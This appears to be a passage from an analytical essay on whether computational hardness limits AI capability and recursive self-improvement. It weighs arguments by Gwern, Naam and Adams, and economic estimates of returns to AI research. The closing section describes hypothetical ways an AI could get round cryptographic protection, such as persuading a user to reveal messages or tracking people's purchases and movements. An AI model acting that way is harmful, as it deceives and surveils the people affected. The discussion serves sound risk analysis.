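Against premise 5, Gwern argues that small advantages add up over a lifetime. Intelligence matters little in any one everyday decision, but it correlates strongly with long-term outcomes because its benefits are consistent while luck tends to cancel out. Advantages can also multiply when a result is the product of several factors, so someone who is 5% better at each of ten factors gets a result 63% better. The essay has no comparable figures for AI systems apart from the chess match.

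### Absolute and relative limits

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson's point that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains as well. To defeat humanity, robots would only need heuristics that are better than ours, even if still imperfect, rather than a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. P ≠ NP would therefore limit what any agent can do without limiting how far one agent can be ahead of another.

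Naam could answer that if everyone faces the same limit, everyone stays about equally capable. Gwern raises this point himself against lazygraduatestudent, who had remarked that humans can't do the hard tasks either. Whether the answer works depends on how close people already are to the limit. Suppose the best possible plan for some task scores 100 and no feasible method gets more than 60. If human planners score 20, an AI could still score three times as much. If they score 58, an AI can gain at most 2. A hardness theorem can establish the limit of 60, but human performance has to be measured.

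Some writers still think that hardness should restrain forecasts. lazygraduatestudent lists flight scheduling, theorem proving and finding bugs in programs as natural problems that are hard in theory and in practice, and argues that an AI would do better than humans at all of them but still fall far short of the best possible results. Designing intelligent systems might be equally hard. If humans took 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, that AI might need 100 years to make its own design twice as good, even with much more computing power. These numbers are only an illustration of why human-level AI doesn't by itself guarantee rapid self-improvement.

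Keith Adams goes further in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed. He argues that forecasts of superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition, whereas complexity theory defines hardness precisely, in a way that applies to every solver, however clever. Hard problems occur so often in nature, he writes, that they will probably "box in" AI systems just as they do people. He also suggests deliberately building barriers for AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

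Adams's examples of hard problems are the shortest round trip, SAT and the knapsack problem. A fast program can pack a knapsack to within 1% of the best value, so the problem's NP-hardness does little to limit an AI. Cryptography is a much better example, because the defender chooses the inputs and a nearly correct key is worthless. But Adams admits that he has no general way to turn cryptography into AI safety. He demands that people who propose drastic measures against AI use a formalism at least as strict as complexity theory. His claim about natural barriers would not meet that standard, since he cites no theorem about the sizes, inputs and approximations that matter in a natural task.

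### Measured returns to research

Gwern concludes that bounding AI through computing resources requires a much more detailed analysis linking algorithms to capability, capability to performance on many tasks, and performance to consequences. Economists have begun to measure one of these links, how much AI progress a given research effort produces. These measurements are more directly relevant to Naam's question than a complexity class is, because they don't require a formal definition of the design problem and they include the effect of every heuristic, approximation and change of problem that researchers use.

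In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or more computing power. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given capability. The paper's central quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate at which researchers and AI systems improve algorithmic efficiency when that efficiency rises by 1%.

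Higher efficiency affects this rate in two ways. Past progress may have used up the easy ideas, and better AI does more of the research. Suppose that, apart from AI's help, a 1% gain in efficiency makes improvements arrive only 0.3% faster. Suppose the same gain also raises AI capabilities by 0.5%, and each 1% increase in capabilities speeds up research by 1%. The total elasticity is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.8, so efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Progress accelerates by itself only if the total is above 1.

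Cunningham and colleagues express this threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from the speedups AI engineers report that the figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. On this estimate the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they call the calculation rough and note that the figure has been rising. They add that bottlenecks could weaken the loop later, such as shortages of computing power for experiments or of people with good research judgment.

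Tadepalli's later calibration leaves the question more open. Under Naam's square law, reaching capability N takes N² units of work, so doubling the total work multiplies capability by √2, which is half a doubling. That is a return to research of 0.5, and self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for the amount of research that AI gets out of a fixed stock of computers, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The square law's 0.5 is compatible with this estimate but near the pessimistic end of the interval. The share of research tasks that AI can do must also grow fast enough, and the estimate for that is 3.45, again with a wide interval.

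Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for either would stop the process.

Naam himself now argues mainly from data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He used OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without human help, the models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give an 80% success rate on tasks of around 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. Naam warns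 that the two sets of tasks differ and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reported that the gap had widened between June and October.

These records show how far AI can work alone, but AI can also speed up research by helping people. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic is due to AI, relying on unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of capability. The post also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics, because programs can check results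 in both fields, which lets AI practise thousands of times. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle any of this disagreement, though new measurements could settle much of it.

### Other routes to the same outcome

To test whether a hard problem limits what an AI can achieve, we should name the outcome it supposedly prevents and ask whether the AI could achieve that outcome without solving the problem.

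The delivery company might want 1,000 parcels delivered by six o'clock at an acceptable cost. Finding the shortest route is only one way to achieve that outcome. The company could also hire another van, offer a discount to customers who accept delivery the next day, or install parcel lockers that replace 1,000 addresses with 100 stops. Someone who claims that the difficulty of route planning makes the outcome impossible has to show that these alternatives fail too.

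A commenter in the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that people often find ways around intractable problems. Designing an engine or a processor by trying every combination of parts would take far too long, yet engineers design both. The commenter calls this weak evidence that intractable problems rarely block practical goals. It is weak partly because engineers abandon designs that would need an impossible search, so we mostly see the goals they found another way to reach.

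Sometimes people can block the ways around a hard problem. lazygraduatestudent imagines two devices that can run only a text editor and RSA encryption, connected by a wire. To read the messages, an AI would have to break RSA or get physical access to a device. Gwern adds that the programmers may have implemented RSA badly, and an AI could also persuade one of the two users to reveal the text. The hardness of RSA protects the messages only as long as the owners guard against all these other attacks.

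The AI may be able to find out what the two people are planning without the messages. It could watch what they buy and where they go, or work out their plan from what they have done before. The hard task is unavoidable only when the outcome is the task itself, such as proving that no tour of a given map is shorter than the best one known.
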